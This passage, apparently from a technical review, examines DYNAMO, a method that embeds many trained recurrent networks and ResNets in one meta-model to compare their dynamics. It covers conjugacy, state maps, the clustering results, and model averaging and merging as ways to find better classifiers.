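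*JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypernetwork that generates all the recurrent weights from a vector. The vector starts at zero for each recorded trial, and training adjusts it along with the hypernetwork, much as DYNAMO trains θ. Its loss compares activity neuron by neuron, with no state map, so reordering the neurons in one recording would change the fit. This loss suits repeated recordings of the same neurons but not separately trained networks, whose units have no natural correspondence.

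### Image classifiers and blocks as time steps

Cotler and colleagues also apply DYNAMO to convolutional networks, which process an image by applying small filters at every position. They use ResNets, whose layers are grouped into blocks that each add a correction to their input. A ResNet has no time steps, so a block's position in the stack takes the place of time. The image enters only at the start, and the hidden state is what one block passes to the next.

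The meta-model is also a ResNet. In each block, a learned matrix turns θ into one number per channel (the grid of responses from one filter), and the block adds each number to every position in its channel. A standard ResNet arranges its blocks in four stages, and the hidden-state loss compares the networks at the end of each stage.

Each stage needs its own state map, V_{n,t}, because different blocks have different weights and may have different numbers of channels. This weakens the comparison because separate maps can correct the errors of a meta-model with the wrong dynamics. In a recurrent network, one V must work at every step, so such a meta-model will drift away from its target. For example, suppose A and C start from the same state and get no further input. A stays at its starting value, while C holds 0.9ᵗ times that value after t steps. A meta-model with θ = 1 fits A exactly, but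 it also fits C's hidden states exactly if V_{C,t}(m) = 0.9ᵗm, so only the output loss could separate the two networks.

For ResNets, the hidden-state loss is therefore closer to a layer-by-layer comparison of representations than to a comparison of dynamics.

### Changing a base model's coordinates

Cotler and colleagues describe DYNAMO's clusters as "less sensitive to reparameterization". The reason is that V can absorb a change in a base model's coordinates. Take a base model with hidden states h(t), and relabel its states with an invertible function Φ. The relabelled network has hidden states Φ(h(t)) and the same outputs. If the meta-model imitates the original perfectly, then V(m(t)) = h(t) at every step. Define a new state map V′(m) = Φ(V(m)). Then

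V′(m(t)) = Φ(V(m(t))) = Φ(h(t)),

so the meta-model imitates the relabelled network perfectly too, with the same weights and the same θ. The step from A to B is an instance, with Φ(h) = 2h.

The argument works only if training can produce V′. A linear V can absorb reorderings, sign flips, rescalings and any other invertible linear mixing of units, but not a nonlinear relabelling. Cotler and colleagues write V as a matrix acting on the hidden state when they discuss conjugacy, and their table of training settings lists no layers or units for it. Both details suggest that V is linear, though the loss does not require it. Godara and colleagues argue that any method for detecting conjugacy must assume which relabellings to allow, and that it is better to state this assumption than to leave it implicit in the alignment procedure.

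Real imitations are also imperfect, and the remaining error depends on the coordinates. Reordering units or flipping their signs leaves the squared error, and therefore the best θ, unchanged, but rescaling units can change both. B's hidden states are twice A's, so the same relative error adds four times as much to the loss, and training will give B's fit priority over A's. Uneven rescaling can move an embedding even when the population has only one member. Suppose a network has two units, one that keeps all of its total and one that keeps nine tenths. A one-unit meta-model can't reproduce both, so its best θ lies somewhere between 0.9 and 1. Multiplying the leaky unit's activity by 100 and dividing its readout weight by 100 doesn't change the outputs, but errors in that unit then count 10,000 times as much, and the best θ moves close to 0.9. Putting every unit on a common scale before training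 would remove this effect, but it would also give units that barely respond the same weight as those that do the computation.

Even a perfect fit doesn't guarantee equal embeddings. With the meta-model m(t+1) = θ²m(t) + x(t), A could end up at θ = 1 and B at θ = −1, and every loss would be zero. No term in the loss draws the embeddings of similar networks together, so whether they end up close depends on where each θ starts and how smoothly the meta-model's behaviour varies with θ.

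### Matches that do not require the same dynamics

The opposite error is also possible, because V may discard part of the meta-model's state. Consider a two-unit meta-model that runs an integrator and a leaky integrator side by side:

p(t+1) = p(t) + x(t),  q(t+1) = 0.9 q(t) + x(t).

Let V(p, q) = p for A and V(p, q) = q for C. Both maps are linear and give zero hidden-state loss. The meta-model does not use θ, so with λ = 0 two networks with different dynamics can have identical embeddings.

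Cotler and colleagues' meta-model could do this on a larger scale, since its 512 units could hold complete, unconnected copies of two 256-unit GRUs. Twenty complete copies would need 5,120 units, but compressed copies would need fewer, because most of a trained network's activity often lies in a few dimensions. If V is linear, each state map has 512 × 256 = 131,072 entries, while θ has 16. Together, the maps for 20 base models would have about twice as many adjustable numbers as the meta-model's recurrent layer. Much of what distinguishes the base models could therefore end up in the maps. This doesn't always happen, since Cotler and colleagues still found clusters with λ = 0.

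Setting λ above zero helps when the outputs differ. All base models share the readout G̃, which doesn't depend on V, so the meta-model can't give A's output for one network and C's for another unless θ changes something. But that change could be trivial, such as setting a switch that makes the readout use p or q. The distance between the two embeddings would then reflect the switch's setting rather than the rate at which C forgets.

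The output loss can't distinguish networks that produce the same outputs in different ways. For example, the network that keeps separate totals of its positive and negative inputs has the same outputs as A but is not conjugate to it. If the meta-model copies this two-total network, with states p₊ and p₋, then the state map for that network is the identity, and the state map for A is V(p₊, p₋) = p₊ − p₋. Both losses are then zero for both networks, at any λ, with the same θ.

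What perfect imitation requires is weaker than conjugacy. Cotler and colleagues point out that the hidden-state loss is zero whenever

F_n(x, V_n(m)) = V_n(F̃(θ_n, x, m))

and the two networks start from matching states. This is the conjugacy equation without the demand that V_n have an inverse. In fact, no continuous map from a 512-dimensional space to a 256-dimensional one can have an inverse, because such a map must send some pairs of different states to the same state. V_n could still be invertible on the smaller set of states that the meta-model visits, which is what a claim of conjugacy would need. The loss does not check for this. A researcher could do so by training a second map from the base model's states back to the meta-model's and measuring how well it recovers them. For A and the two-total network, this test would fail, since the difference p₊ − p₋ doesn't determine the two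 totals.

A more flexible V would make false matches easier. Suppose every input is 0 or 1 and the meta-model follows m(t+1) = 0.1 m(t) + x(t). After the inputs 1, 0, 1, its state is 1.01. The digits of its state record all the inputs, latest first, so a sufficiently flexible V could compute any base model's hidden state from them. For the inputs above, it would return 2 for A and 1.81 for C. The meta-model would fit every base model's hidden states with one θ, even though it only stores the inputs.

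Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a similar result for causal abstraction. This method tests whether a network implements an algorithm by mapping the network's hidden states to the algorithm's variables and then intervening on them. If the maps can be arbitrary invertible functions, then under fairly weak conditions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, nonlinear maps perfectly matched an algorithm for a grammatical task to language models with random weights, which can't perform the task. The maps in this method can differ from layer to layer, as DYNAMO's do for ResNets.

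Restricting V to linear maps rules out the digit-reading trick but not the side-by-side meta-model. It may also make DYNAMO separate networks that differ only by a nonlinear relabelling. Neuroscientists face the same choice when they map brain activity to models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that some consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others consider linearity needlessly restrictive.

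### Cost and related methods

Comparing every pair in a population of 20 networks takes 190 comparisons. For the 2,880 networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on each task, it would take about 4.1 million. DYNAMO needs one embedding and one state map per network, so the number of embeddings and maps grows in proportion to the population rather than its square. A researcher could add a network later by freezing the meta-model and fitting only a new θ and V, provided the meta-model can already produce the new network's dynamics.

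DYNAMO saves less compute than these counts suggest. Once the hidden states have been recorded, a measure such as SVCCA needs only linear algebra for each pair, whereas DYNAMO has to train a network. Cotler and colleagues trained their recurrent meta-models for 100 passes through the data, compared with 20 for most of the base models. For a few dozen networks, pairwise comparison may well take less compute. Adding a network to the population also leaves the existing pairwise distances unchanged, while retraining a meta-model can move every embedding.

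In return, DYNAMO makes it possible to average networks and search for better ones, because a point between two embeddings is a value of θ that the meta-model can run. A table of distances doesn't allow this, since a point between two networks on an MDS plot doesn't correspond to a network.

The training resembles knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs and, in some versions, its hidden states. Distillation usually aims to produce one good student, often smaller than its teacher, and a student with several teachers typically learns a blend of them. DYNAMO's meta-model is larger than the base models and has to keep them distinct. If a base model misclassifies a review, the meta-model should reproduce that mistake when imitating it.

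Base models can differ in size and architecture, since each has its own state map, and they can perform different tasks. Cotler and colleagues trained one meta-model on both film-review and news classifiers. But all base models must take the same kind of input, because the meta-model receives the same input x(t) at each step as the network it imitates. DYNAMO can't compare a language model that reads characters with one that reads words, because after five steps the first may have read only one word while the second has read a whole phrase.

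## What DYNAMO's clusters show

Even perfect imitation doesn't guarantee that similar networks have nearby embeddings, so only experiments can show whether they do. Cotler and colleagues built populations of networks that fell into known groups, by amount of training data, architecture or task, and found that the embeddings mostly fell into the same groups. The reason is less clear, because the groups usually differed in more than the property they were named for.

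### Groups of text classifiers

Most of the recurrent base models were GRUs that classified film reviews from IMDB, a standard dataset, as positive or negative. Cotler and colleagues set aside half of the 25,000 training reviews for the meta-model, which needs no labels because its targets are the base models' hidden states and outputs. They trained some GRUs on all of the remaining 12,500 reviews, some on half and some on a quarter. The embeddings of these GRUs separated clearly by amount of training data in a plot of the first two principal components.

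The embeddings also separated GRUs from vanilla networks that performed the same task, and sentiment GRUs from GRUs that sorted news items from the AG News dataset by subject. In a fourth population, each base model was a snapshot of a sentiment GRU after one of its 20 passes through the data, so the plot showed how a network's embedding moves during training.

In these four populations, two to six principal components accounted for 95% of the variance in the embeddings, which had 16 dimensions (32 for the snapshots). The networks may still have differed in more than two to six ways, because the state maps can absorb many differences, and a direction in which θ varies little may have a large effect on the meta-model.

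A clean split between two groups of ten is unlikely to be an accident. There are 92,378 ways to divide 20 networks into two tens, but a straight line can divide 20 points in a plane in at most 191 ways. If the embeddings were unrelated to the groups, a line would separate them at most about 0.2% of the time. The same test would be worthless in all 16 dimensions, because a flat boundary there can produce almost any division of 20 points. So the groups are real, but they differed in several respects at once.

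| Groups | Intended difference | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment GRUs with three amounts of data | 12,500, 6,250 or 3,125 reviews | About 1,960, 980 or 500 weight updates |
| GRUs and vanilla networks | Architecture | A learning rate ten times lower for the vanilla networks, and 50 passes instead of 20 |
| Sentiment GRUs and news GRUs | Task | The texts that the networks read |

Every GRU made 20 passes through its training data in batches of 128 reviews, so a network with a quarter of the data received about a quarter as many updates. Its embedding may reflect the shorter training rather than the smaller dataset. Training every network for the same number of updates would separate the two effects. In a later population, all the networks in the half-data group learned from the same half, so their common position might reflect those particular reviews. Training ten networks on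 ten different halves would test this.

The split by architecture is the most direct evidence on whether DYNAMO groups networks by algorithm. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found approximate line attractors in both GRU and vanilla sentiment networks, and IMDB was one of their datasets. Judged by their fixed points, the two architectures solve the task in the same way, yet DYNAMO separates them. In the earlier comparison of 2,880 networks on each task, SVCCA grouped networks by architecture and fixed-point graphs mostly did not, so DYNAMO behaves more like SVCCA here. The separation may be correct, since gated networks can have additional slow modes that would count as different dynamics under conjugacy. But it could equally come from how each architecture represents the same running total, or from the different training settings.

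Independent evidence indicates that the networks DYNAMO split by task differ in their dynamics. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, studied networks that sort texts into several categories. A word such as "football" pushes the hidden state towards the sports category, and a region of nearly fixed points preserves the running total of evidence for each category. Only the differences between the totals affect the decision, so N categories require N − 1 numbers. The nearly fixed points fill a triangle with three categories and a tetrahedron with the four categories of AG News. A sentiment network needs only one number, so its nearly fixed points form a line. A network with a line of these points is not conjugate to one with a triangle or tetrahedron, so DYNAMO was right to separate them. A much cruder method could also have separated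 them, since the networks give different kinds of answer.

### Removing the outputs from the loss

With λ = 1, embeddings can separate because the networks' outputs differ, even if their hidden states are alike. Networks trained on less data usually make more mistakes, and the meta-model has to reproduce those mistakes. With λ = 0, the embeddings depend only on the hidden states.

Cotler and colleagues tried this on image classifiers. The base models were 34-layer networks called ResNet-34s, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The networks in one population differed in how much training data they received. Those in another differed in data augmentation, which alters training images at random so that a network learns to ignore the alterations. "Weak" augmentation shifted and mirrored the images, while "strong" augmentation used RandAugment, which applies a wider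 range of distortions.

| Difference between ResNet groups | Outputs and hidden states (λ = 1) | Hidden states only (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | Clear separation | No detectable separation |
| Augmentation | Clear separation | Weak separation |

The separation by amount of data therefore depended on the outputs. Cotler and colleagues infer that augmentation changes a network's features more than the amount of data does. That is plausible, but the separate state maps at each stage may have hidden a real difference between the groups.

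More recent work supports the part of the inference that concerns augmentation. In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) trained image classifiers with random noise added to patches of the training images. They then compared the networks' hidden states on 10,000 unaltered test images, after aligning them with the best rotation and rescaling. Weak noise changed the hidden states about as much as a different random seed did, and noise with a standard deviation above roughly 0.2 changed them more. The effect of strong augmentation can therefore be distinguished from ordinary variation between runs.

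For the recurrent networks, groups remained visible at λ = 0, although their arrangement changed. The embeddings of the news GRUs drew much closer together than those of the sentiment GRUs. Cotler and colleagues conclude that the news networks have much more similar dynamics, but text length could also explain the result. News items in this dataset typically have a few dozen words and IMDB reviews have hundreds. Small differences in dynamics have less time to build up over short inputs, as with networks A and C. Cutting the reviews to the length of the news items would test this explanation.

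The result at λ = 0 is also relevant to the concern that a meta-model could run several solutions side by side and use the state maps to select among them. Vermani and colleagues found this problem with simulated recordings of oscillations at different speeds. They fitted one shared dynamical system with a separate linear map for each recording and no embedding, which is close to DYNAMO without θ. When they trained it on two recordings, the shared system either learned separate solutions or fitted only one recording well. With 20 recordings, it learned a more coherent loop but could not reproduce the different speeds. When they added a one-number embedding that adjusted the system's weights, the number closely tracked the speed.

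A larger population thus leaves less room for separate solutions and increases the embedding's role. But the oscillations were much simpler than text classification, so DYNAMO's meta-model may have behaved differently. The groups that remained at λ = 0 show that the embeddings carried some information about hidden activity, but not how much of that information the state maps carried instead.

### Other ways to measure the distance

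The hidden-state loss normally squares each error (the L2 distance), so a few large errors can dominate it. An error of 1 contributes ten times as much as ten errors of 0.1 combined. With absolute errors (the L1 distance), the two contributions are equal. ReLU units often output zero, so a ResNet's hidden states contain many zeros, and Cotler and colleagues reasoned that the L1 distance would suit such sparse states better. The L1 distance separated weak from strong augmentation more clearly than L2 did, and the first principal component explained a larger share of the variance.

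The reason for this choice didn't depend on the result. But a researcher who doesn't already know the groups can't tell which distance gives the better map, and clearer separation doesn't always make a map more accurate. Two networks that run the same algorithm on different scales should be close together under any distance.

Cotler and colleagues also compared DYNAMO with SVCCA on the sentiment networks, computing the SVCCA distance between every pair and plotting the results with multidimensional scaling. They object that the axes had no evident meaning, but that is true of any map made this way. A more interesting difference is that the groups by amount of training data were less apparent than in the DYNAMO plots. However, the main DYNAMO plots also used the networks' outputs, which SVCCA does not, so the plots with λ = 0 make a fairer comparison.

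A clear win over SVCCA also wouldn't show that DYNAMO beats other measures. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 measures of representational similarity on networks with known groups. One of its scores is 1 when, under a given measure, every pair of networks from the same group is more similar than every pair from different groups. When the groups differed in augmentation, SVCCA scored 0.40 on a set of image classifiers and CKA scored 0.90. On a set of language classifiers, both scored 0.61. No measure did best throughout, so the comparison on IMDB can't replace comparisons on other tasks.

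### Line attractors in the meta-model

To find out what the positions of the embeddings meant, Cotler and colleagues trained another meta-model on 20 sentiment networks, ten trained on all the available data and ten on half of it. The embeddings again formed two clusters. They then searched for fixed points at seven values of θ: the centre of each cluster, one member of each, two points in between, and a point where the meta-model classified reviews more accurately than any base model.

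The DYNAMO paper used the same kind of search as Sussillo and Barak, with the input set to zero, starting from hidden states that the meta-model visited on a typical batch of reviews. The resulting points formed a line attractor at each θ. The line attractors had very similar shapes within a cluster and changed smoothly between the clusters, from short and fat at the half-data end to tall and thin at the full-data end.

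The two clusters therefore contain versions of the same mechanism, although a reader could easily take their separation on the plot to mean that there are two.

The similarity within a cluster is weaker evidence than it appears, because all the line attractors belong to the meta-model. Its update rule varies continuously with θ, so a small enough change in θ must leave its dynamics nearly unchanged, whatever the base models do. The result applies to the base models only as far as the meta-model imitates them accurately. If the imitation is exact, V_n maps the meta-model's fixed points to fixed points of base model n, as a conjugacy would. If it is slightly wrong at such a point, the base model moves slightly instead of staying put. A steady error of 0.001 per step adds up to 0.1 after 100 words, which has little effect on the loss but is enough to turn a fixed point into a slowly drifting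 one. Training also never included an input of zero, since every input was a word. This gap matters less, though, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the average word vector in their sentiment networks was almost exactly zero. Searching for fixed points in the base models themselves would avoid both problems, and a method for doing so already existed.

The shapes also need careful interpretation, because a state map can stretch or shrink the meta-model's line, so a short line at one θ may correspond to a long one in the base model. The shared readout limits how much the map can do this. In the sentiment networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied, the line ran roughly along the readout direction, so a longer line allowed more extreme outputs. If the same is true of the meta-model's lines, "tall" may mean that the networks with more data made more confident predictions.

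The width of an attractor can depend on how quickly the network returns to the line. Suppose the search accepts any state that moves less than 0.001 in a step. If displacements from the line halve at every step, the accepted states lie within 0.002 of it. If displacements shrink by only 1% per step, states up to 0.1 away also qualify, and the attractor looks 50 times as wide. A fat attractor may therefore be a line attractor with a second slow direction. The eigenvalues at the fixed points would show whether the half-data networks had one.

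### The argument that clustered networks are conjugate

In an appendix, Cotler and colleagues give a four-step argument that all the networks in a cluster may be topologically conjugate. They call this interpretation "speculative but plausible".

1. The hidden-state loss is small, so F_n(x, V_n(m)) ≈ V_n(F̃(θ_n, x, m)) for each base model n.
2. Each θ_n lies close to the centre of its cluster, θ̄, so the same relation holds approximately with θ̄ in place of θ_n.
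3. If V_n has an inverse, it is a conjugacy between base model n and the meta-model at θ̄.
4. Two systems that are conjugate to a third are conjugate to each other, so all members of the cluster are conjugate.

The third step requires each V_n to be invertible on the states the meta-model visits. Cotler and colleagues assume this but don't test it. Chen and colleagues later addressed the question directly with a method that learns a map between two models' states and keeps it as close to one-to-one as possible.

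The second step would be a problem even with perfect inverses. Replacing θ_n with θ̄ changes the update rule slightly, and a slight change preserves conjugacy only in structurally stable systems. For example, a system that multiplies its state by 0.5 is conjugate to one that multiplies it by 0.51, if neither receives input. But a system that multiplies its state by 1 is not conjugate to one that multiplies it by 0.999, just as network A is not conjugate to C. Line attractors have eigenvalues of 1, so they are about the worst case for this step.

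In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) show how easily such attractors break. They built a two-unit network with a line attractor and changed its weights slightly. Depending on the change, the line became either a single stable point or two stable points with a saddle between them. No two of these three systems are conjugate. But in both altered networks, states still settled quickly near the old line and then drifted slowly along it, so all three systems would behave much alike over a short period.

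The same applies to trained sentiment networks. A memory that lasts about 1,000 words, like the slowest one Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured, corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 0.999, so the "line" is a region where the network's state drifts slowly. Two networks could have line attractors that look identical in a plot while their states drift towards different numbers of fixed points. The difference would hardly matter within a single review, but the networks would not be conjugate.

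The fourth step has a related weakness. If system A is exactly conjugate to B, and B to C, then A is conjugate to C, but errors can accumulate when the matches are only approximate. In the hand-built meta-model, where θ is the fraction of the state that survives each time step, networks with θ = 0.9 and θ = 1 both lie within 0.05 of a centre at 0.95, although the effect of past inputs fades in the first network and persists indefinitely in the second.

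Despite these objections, networks in a DYNAMO cluster could be close approximations to the same ideal integrator without being conjugate to one another. Ságodi and colleagues use an existing theorem to show that a small change to a bounded, strongly attracting line attractor leaves a slow curve of the same shape in nearly the same place. They also show that the greatest speed along such a curve limits how large a change is needed to restore an exact attractor. For classifying reviews of limited length, approximating the same integrator may be a more useful similarity than conjugacy. Measuring the speed along each base model's slow curve would test how close the approximation is.

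### Missing controls

Cotler and colleagues say their clusters are less sensitive to reparameterisation than a comparison of weights. The clusters support this indirectly, because networks that start from different random weights have no shared ordering of units but still cluster together. However, the researchers do not report reparameterising a network and embedding the copy alongside the original. One such test could reorder a GRU's units and flip some of their signs. A linear state map can absorb both changes, so the copy should receive the same embedding. Every θ starts at zero, which should help, but if the state maps start from different random values, training might still give the two networks different embeddings.

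The distance between a network and its copy would also give the published plots the scale they lack. If copies lie 0.1 apart and separately trained networks lie 0.11 apart, the spread within a cluster is mostly noise from training the meta-model. If copies lie only 0.01 apart, the spread reflects differences between the networks.

Cotler and colleagues judged the clusters by eye and gave no score for them. It would be easy to compute one of the scores that Klabunde and colleagues use, the proportion of comparisons in which a network lies closer to a member of its own group than to a member of another. Unrelated embeddings would score about 50%. Such a score would replace "clear" and "weak" with numbers and allow a fair comparison with SVCCA or CKA on the same networks.

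The DYNAMO paper also doesn't compare embeddings across repeated runs. If a second meta-model were trained on the same networks from new random weights, the axes of its embedding space might not match those of the first. The pattern of distances between networks should survive if it reflects the base models, which could be checked by correlating the pairwise distances from the two runs.

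## Averaging and searching among models in the embedding space

Cotler and colleagues averaged trained networks and searched for better ones by running DYNAMO's meta-model at values of θ that don't belong to any base model. The one-unit integrators show how the more obvious method, averaging two networks' weights, can fail.

Averaging A's weights, (1, 1, 1), with B's, (1, 2, 0.5), gives an integrator that outputs 1.125 times its running total. An integrator with weights (1, k, 1/k) computes the same thing as A for any k except zero, and averaging its weights with A's multiplies the output by (2 + k + 1/k)/4. This factor is about 250 for k = 1,000. It is zero for k = −1, so the averaged network always outputs zero even though both original networks are perfect integrators.

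In the meta-model fitted by hand earlier, A and B share the embedding θ = 1, so their average is also 1 and gives the correct integrator. Averaging A's embedding with C's gives θ = 0.95, which corresponds to a network that keeps 95% of its total at each step. After 50 inputs of 1, this network outputs 18.5, while the average of A's and C's outputs is 30. Averaging embeddings therefore differs from using an ensemble, which runs all the networks and averages their outputs.

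Averaging embeddings can also fail. In the earlier example of a meta-model that squares θ, A could end up at θ = 1 and B at θ = −1. Their average, θ = 0, is a network that remembers only its latest input. Experiments are needed to show whether averaging embeddings works.

### Why averaged weights lose the computation

Reordering can do more damage than rescaling. For example, suppose A has an idle second unit and is averaged with a copy in which the two units are swapped. The units' recurrent weights are 1 and 0 in the original and 0 and 1 in the copy. Averaging gives both units a recurrent weight of 0.5, so the new network loses half of its total at every step. After 50 inputs of 1, it outputs 1 instead of 50. Swapping the copy's units back before averaging would prevent this.

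Plain averaging also works poorly for trained recurrent networks. *Wasserstein Barycenter-based Model Fusion and Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Akash, Li and García Trillos, 2022) compares averages of independently trained networks made with and without first matching their units. Two of its tasks resemble those in the DYNAMO paper: classifying short phrases from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative, and sorting AG News items into four subjects.

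| Networks | Accuracy of originals | Plain average | Average after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, LSTM | 90.3% | 74.3% | 84.0% |
| Sentiment, vanilla | 87.3% | 73.9% | 82.6% |
| News, LSTM | 92.4% | 74.0% | 88.0% |
| News, vanilla | 88.7% | 40.8% | 61.0% |

The matching has to account for the recurrent weights. When LSTMs read images of handwritten digits one row at a time, matching units by their input weights alone gave an averaged network with 67.7% accuracy. Including the recurrent weights raised the accuracy to 93.3%. Even so, every matched average in the table is less accurate than the networks it combines.

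### Aligning networks before averaging them

Most work on this problem concerns networks without recurrence. Its standard measure is the loss barrier, which is how far the loss along the straight line between two networks' weights rises above the average loss at the two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, tried three ways of reordering one network's units to match another's. The first pairs units that respond similarly to the same data. The second pairs units with similar weights, which takes seconds and requires no data. The third adjusts the pairing by gradient descent to lower the merged network's loss. This works best but takes far more computation. They produced the first pair of independently trained ResNets with no barrier, but only after making the networks much wider than usual.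 On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the barrier fell by 67%. They also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect, and concluded that connectivity comes from how networks are trained and not from the architecture alone.

Imperfect matching also causes what Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, call variance collapse. In an averaged network, the variance of the units' activations shrinks with each layer, until units in deep layers respond almost identically to every input. If two signals have equal variance and a correlation of c, their average has (1 + c)/2 times that variance, so averaging two signals with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a quarter. *REPAIR* restores each unit's statistics to their level in the original networks.

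*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) gives a new explanation of why averaging sometimes works. Ito, Yamada and colleagues averaged VGG-11 image classifiers with 16 times the usual width, without reordering their neurons. The merged network's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the originals, compared with 7 points below them when neurons were first matched by weights. In networks this wide, each network's weights respond only weakly to the other network's activity, so both computations run side by side in the merged network. Averaging halves the signal at each layer, but this weakens the output uniformly and so doesn't change how the categories are ranked. The merged network therefore gives nearly the same answers as an ensemble, and rescaling its outputs corrects its confidence.

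In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) then looked for reorderings that keep two networks apart. For VGG-11 at its normal width on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, plain averaging gave 60.9% accuracy, matching by weights gave 80.4%, and keeping the networks apart gave 87.1%. The original networks scored 86.7%. The method could also merge a classifier of handwritten digits with a classifier of clothing by adding their weights instead of averaging them.

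Successful merging is poor evidence that two networks run the same algorithm, since networks with different tasks can merge. Failure to merge is also poor evidence that they differ, because a suitable reordering may exist that nobody has found. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) makes the related point that two networks can have similar representational geometry and still have weights that don't average well.

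The swapped integrators also show why this approach can't be applied to recurrent networks without changes. They already used separate units, yet the network made by averaging their weights lost half its running total at every step. In a network without recurrence, averaging halves the signal only once per layer, which rescales the output. Adding the two integrators' weights instead would preserve both memories and double the output, which is easy to correct.

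Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can be reparameterised in other ways besides reordering. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, also rotated the vector that passes from layer to layer and trained the alignment to keep the merged network's loss low. The barrier fell from 1.69 to zero for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, and from 4.35 to 0.41 for two small GPT-2-type language models. These transformations leave each network's function unchanged, so the barrier between the image classifiers came entirely from how their weights represented those functions.

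Another approach is to prevent the mismatch. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studied networks in which some weights are fixed to the same values in every training run, which encourages each unit to take the same role each time. This can fail if a unit's inputs are strongly correlated, because its remaining weights can then easily make up for the fixed ones. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained network are far easier to average, partly because, as *Model Merging* (2026) explains, pretraining has already given each unit its role. DYNAMO's base models do not start from a shared pretrained network.

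### Accuracy between and beyond the base models

DYNAMO avoids the matching problem because it never combines the base models' weights. Cotler and colleagues mapped the meta-model's test accuracy across the embedding space for two populations. One contained ten sentiment GRUs trained on half of the available reviews and ten trained on a quarter. The other contained ten sentiment GRUs and ten news GRUs. Accuracy varied smoothly between the embeddings of different base models. When given the average of two base models' embeddings, the meta-model performed about as well on the task they shared as the two base models did.

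They expected that the GRUs' own weights would not interpolate smoothly, but didn't test this. The LSTM results make that expectation reasonable for plain averaging. A fairer comparison would align the GRUs first and report the loss barrier for both methods. Some smoothness was also inevitable because the meta-model is a continuous function of θ. It is more informative that accuracy did not collapse between base models, whereas it would in the example with A at 1 and B at −1.

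Averaging embeddings gives a new setting of the meta-model, but no weights for the original architecture. The averaged embedding also has no state map, so it doesn't determine the hidden states of an averaged 256-unit GRU. Getting such a GRU would require training it, for instance by distilling the meta-model at the averaged θ. Averaging aligned weights, by contrast, directly gives a network of the original size.

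The most accurate points lay outside the convex hull of the base models' embeddings. The hull contains every weighted average of those embeddings, so averaging could not have reached these points. This result is more notable on a two-dimensional map, where 20 points can easily surround a large area, than it would be in 16 dimensions, where the hull of 20 points fills almost none of the space.

Mixing weights can also improve on the original networks, though by much less. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) took wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and moved each one's weights a tenth of the way towards those of an aligned partner, which raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving in a random direction gave no gain, so the improvement depended on what the partner had learned.

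### Searching with a small number of labels

The accuracy maps use test labels, which a practitioner wouldn't have. Cotler and colleagues therefore searched for a good θ using a separate set of labelled reviews 1% the size of the full training set, or 250 reviews if that means all 25,000. They froze the meta-model and took 100 gradient steps on θ, starting from θ = 0. They call this semi-supervised learning, meaning learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.

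| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best base model | 80.3% |
| Meta-model of one half-data GRU, after the search | 81.6% |
| Meta-model of ten half-data GRUs, after the search | 85.4% |
| Meta-model of ten half-data and ten quarter-data GRUs, after the search | 86.4% |

The IMDB test set has 25,000 reviews, so the sampling error is only about 0.2 points, far smaller than the six-point gain. The difference between the last two rows is less certain, because a meta-model retrained from new random weights might score a point higher or lower.

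The improvement does not seem to come mainly from the search continuing in the direction from the quarter-data networks to the half-data networks, which could be read as "more training data". In the third row, the population had no quarter-data networks and so no such direction between groups, yet five of the six points of improvement remained.

### Other explanations for the gain

The meta-model had three advantages over each base model: it was larger, it trained on 12,500 additional reviews without labels, and the search used extra labels. The run with a single base model had the same advantages but reached only 81.6%. That base model, a GRU, may have been less accurate than the best one, so the meta-model's gain over it could be larger than 1.3 points. Still, most of the improvement seems to depend on having many base models.

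An ordinary ensemble has many teachers too. If three classifiers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. GRUs trained on the same task make many of the same mistakes, so a real ensemble would gain less, but it might still match DYNAMO's 86.4%. Cotler and colleagues report results for neither such an ensemble nor a distilled student, such as a 512-unit GRU trained to reproduce the teachers' average output on the 12,500 unlabelled reviews and then tuned on the same extra labels.

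Both comparisons matter because an ensemble is often hard to beat. When Ainsworth and colleagues merged two networks trained on different parts of an image dataset, the merged network had a lower test loss than either original but did worse than their ensemble. Kiss and colleagues beat ordinary ensembles by combining mixed weights with mixed outputs. DYNAMO could be useful even if it only matched an ensemble, because its meta-model has about three times as many input and recurrent weights as one base model, while an ensemble of ten has ten times as many.

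A third comparison would isolate the effect of the search. Training one network to imitate ten or twenty teachers might improve it at every θ, because all the teachers shape the same weights. The meta-model's accuracy at the average of the base models' embeddings, before any search, would show how much of the gain comes from this shared training. The run with one base model can't separate the two effects, because training on a single teacher doesn't push the meta-model to learn a useful range of behaviours for different values of θ.

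Without these comparisons, the result shows that DYNAMO can turn a population of weak classifiers into a stronger one with few labels, but not that arranging the networks by their dynamics helped.

### A score for individual words

To find out what changes as θ approaches the best setting, Cotler and colleagues measured how the meta-model responds to single words. They first found a fixed point h* at which the readout is close to zero, meaning that the evidence so far is balanced. They then fed in one word x and recorded the output after one step,

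o(x) = G̃(F̃(θ, x, h*)).

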